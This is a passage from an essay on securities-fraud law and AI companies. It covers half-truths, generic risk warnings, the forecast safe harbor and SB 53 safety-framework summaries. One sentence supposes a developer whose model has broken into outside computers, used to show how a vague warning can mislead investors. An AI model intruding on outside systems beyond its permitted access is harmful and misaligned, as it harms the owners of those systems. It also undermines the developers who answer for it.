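Upstart's surviving statements were also imprecise. The phrase "significant advantage" was specific enough to be false, but without a number, test or date it was too vague to show investors what the company knew. A statement such as "In 2021, loans approved by our model had 10% lower losses than similar loans approved by credit score" would be harder to attack if it were true and complete, because it reports a result without promising anything about a recession. The law makes it risky to write checkable claims that go beyond the evidence, which is different from penalizing precision.

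A precise claim must also be complete enough not to mislead. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out critical information. If the triage vendor reported 600 out of 600 to investors without mentioning that 19 earlier versions had failed, that would be a half-truth. If it said nothing about testing, it would not break this part of the rule, so a cautious company still has a reason to stay silent.

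Generic warnings give a company less protection when the harm they describe has already happened. In 2023 an appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that misuse of its users' data "could" harm the company when it knew that misuse had already happened. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model has broken into outside computers could mislead investors by writing only that its models "could behave unexpectedly". In CRA's sample, 24 of the 87 suits concerned warnings about AI, including warnings that allegedly described existing problems as possibilities.

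Warnings protect companies more when they accompany forecasts. Many courts read the law as protecting a forecast with meaningful warnings even if the speaker knew the forecast was false. Brinker, in the *Temple Law Review*, argues that this lets companies avoid fraud claims, and wants courts to examine the quality of the warnings. Investors could act on a specific warning such as "our model has never been through a recession", but not on a generic one such as "our results may differ".

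Disclosure laws can prevent a company from staying silent. A company that sells shares to the public must include certain facts in its registration statement, and investors can sue over omissions without showing fraud. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results.

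But a developer can fulfil such a duty without giving a precise answer, for example by writing "we assessed the risk and found it acceptable". SB 53 may even encourage vague frameworks, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own. A commitment not to release a model that scores above 60% on a particular test is much easier to break than a commitment to "apply appropriate safeguards". Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring each summary to include details such as the threshold, the score and the test conditions. A vague summary would then break the law even if nobody could prove it false.
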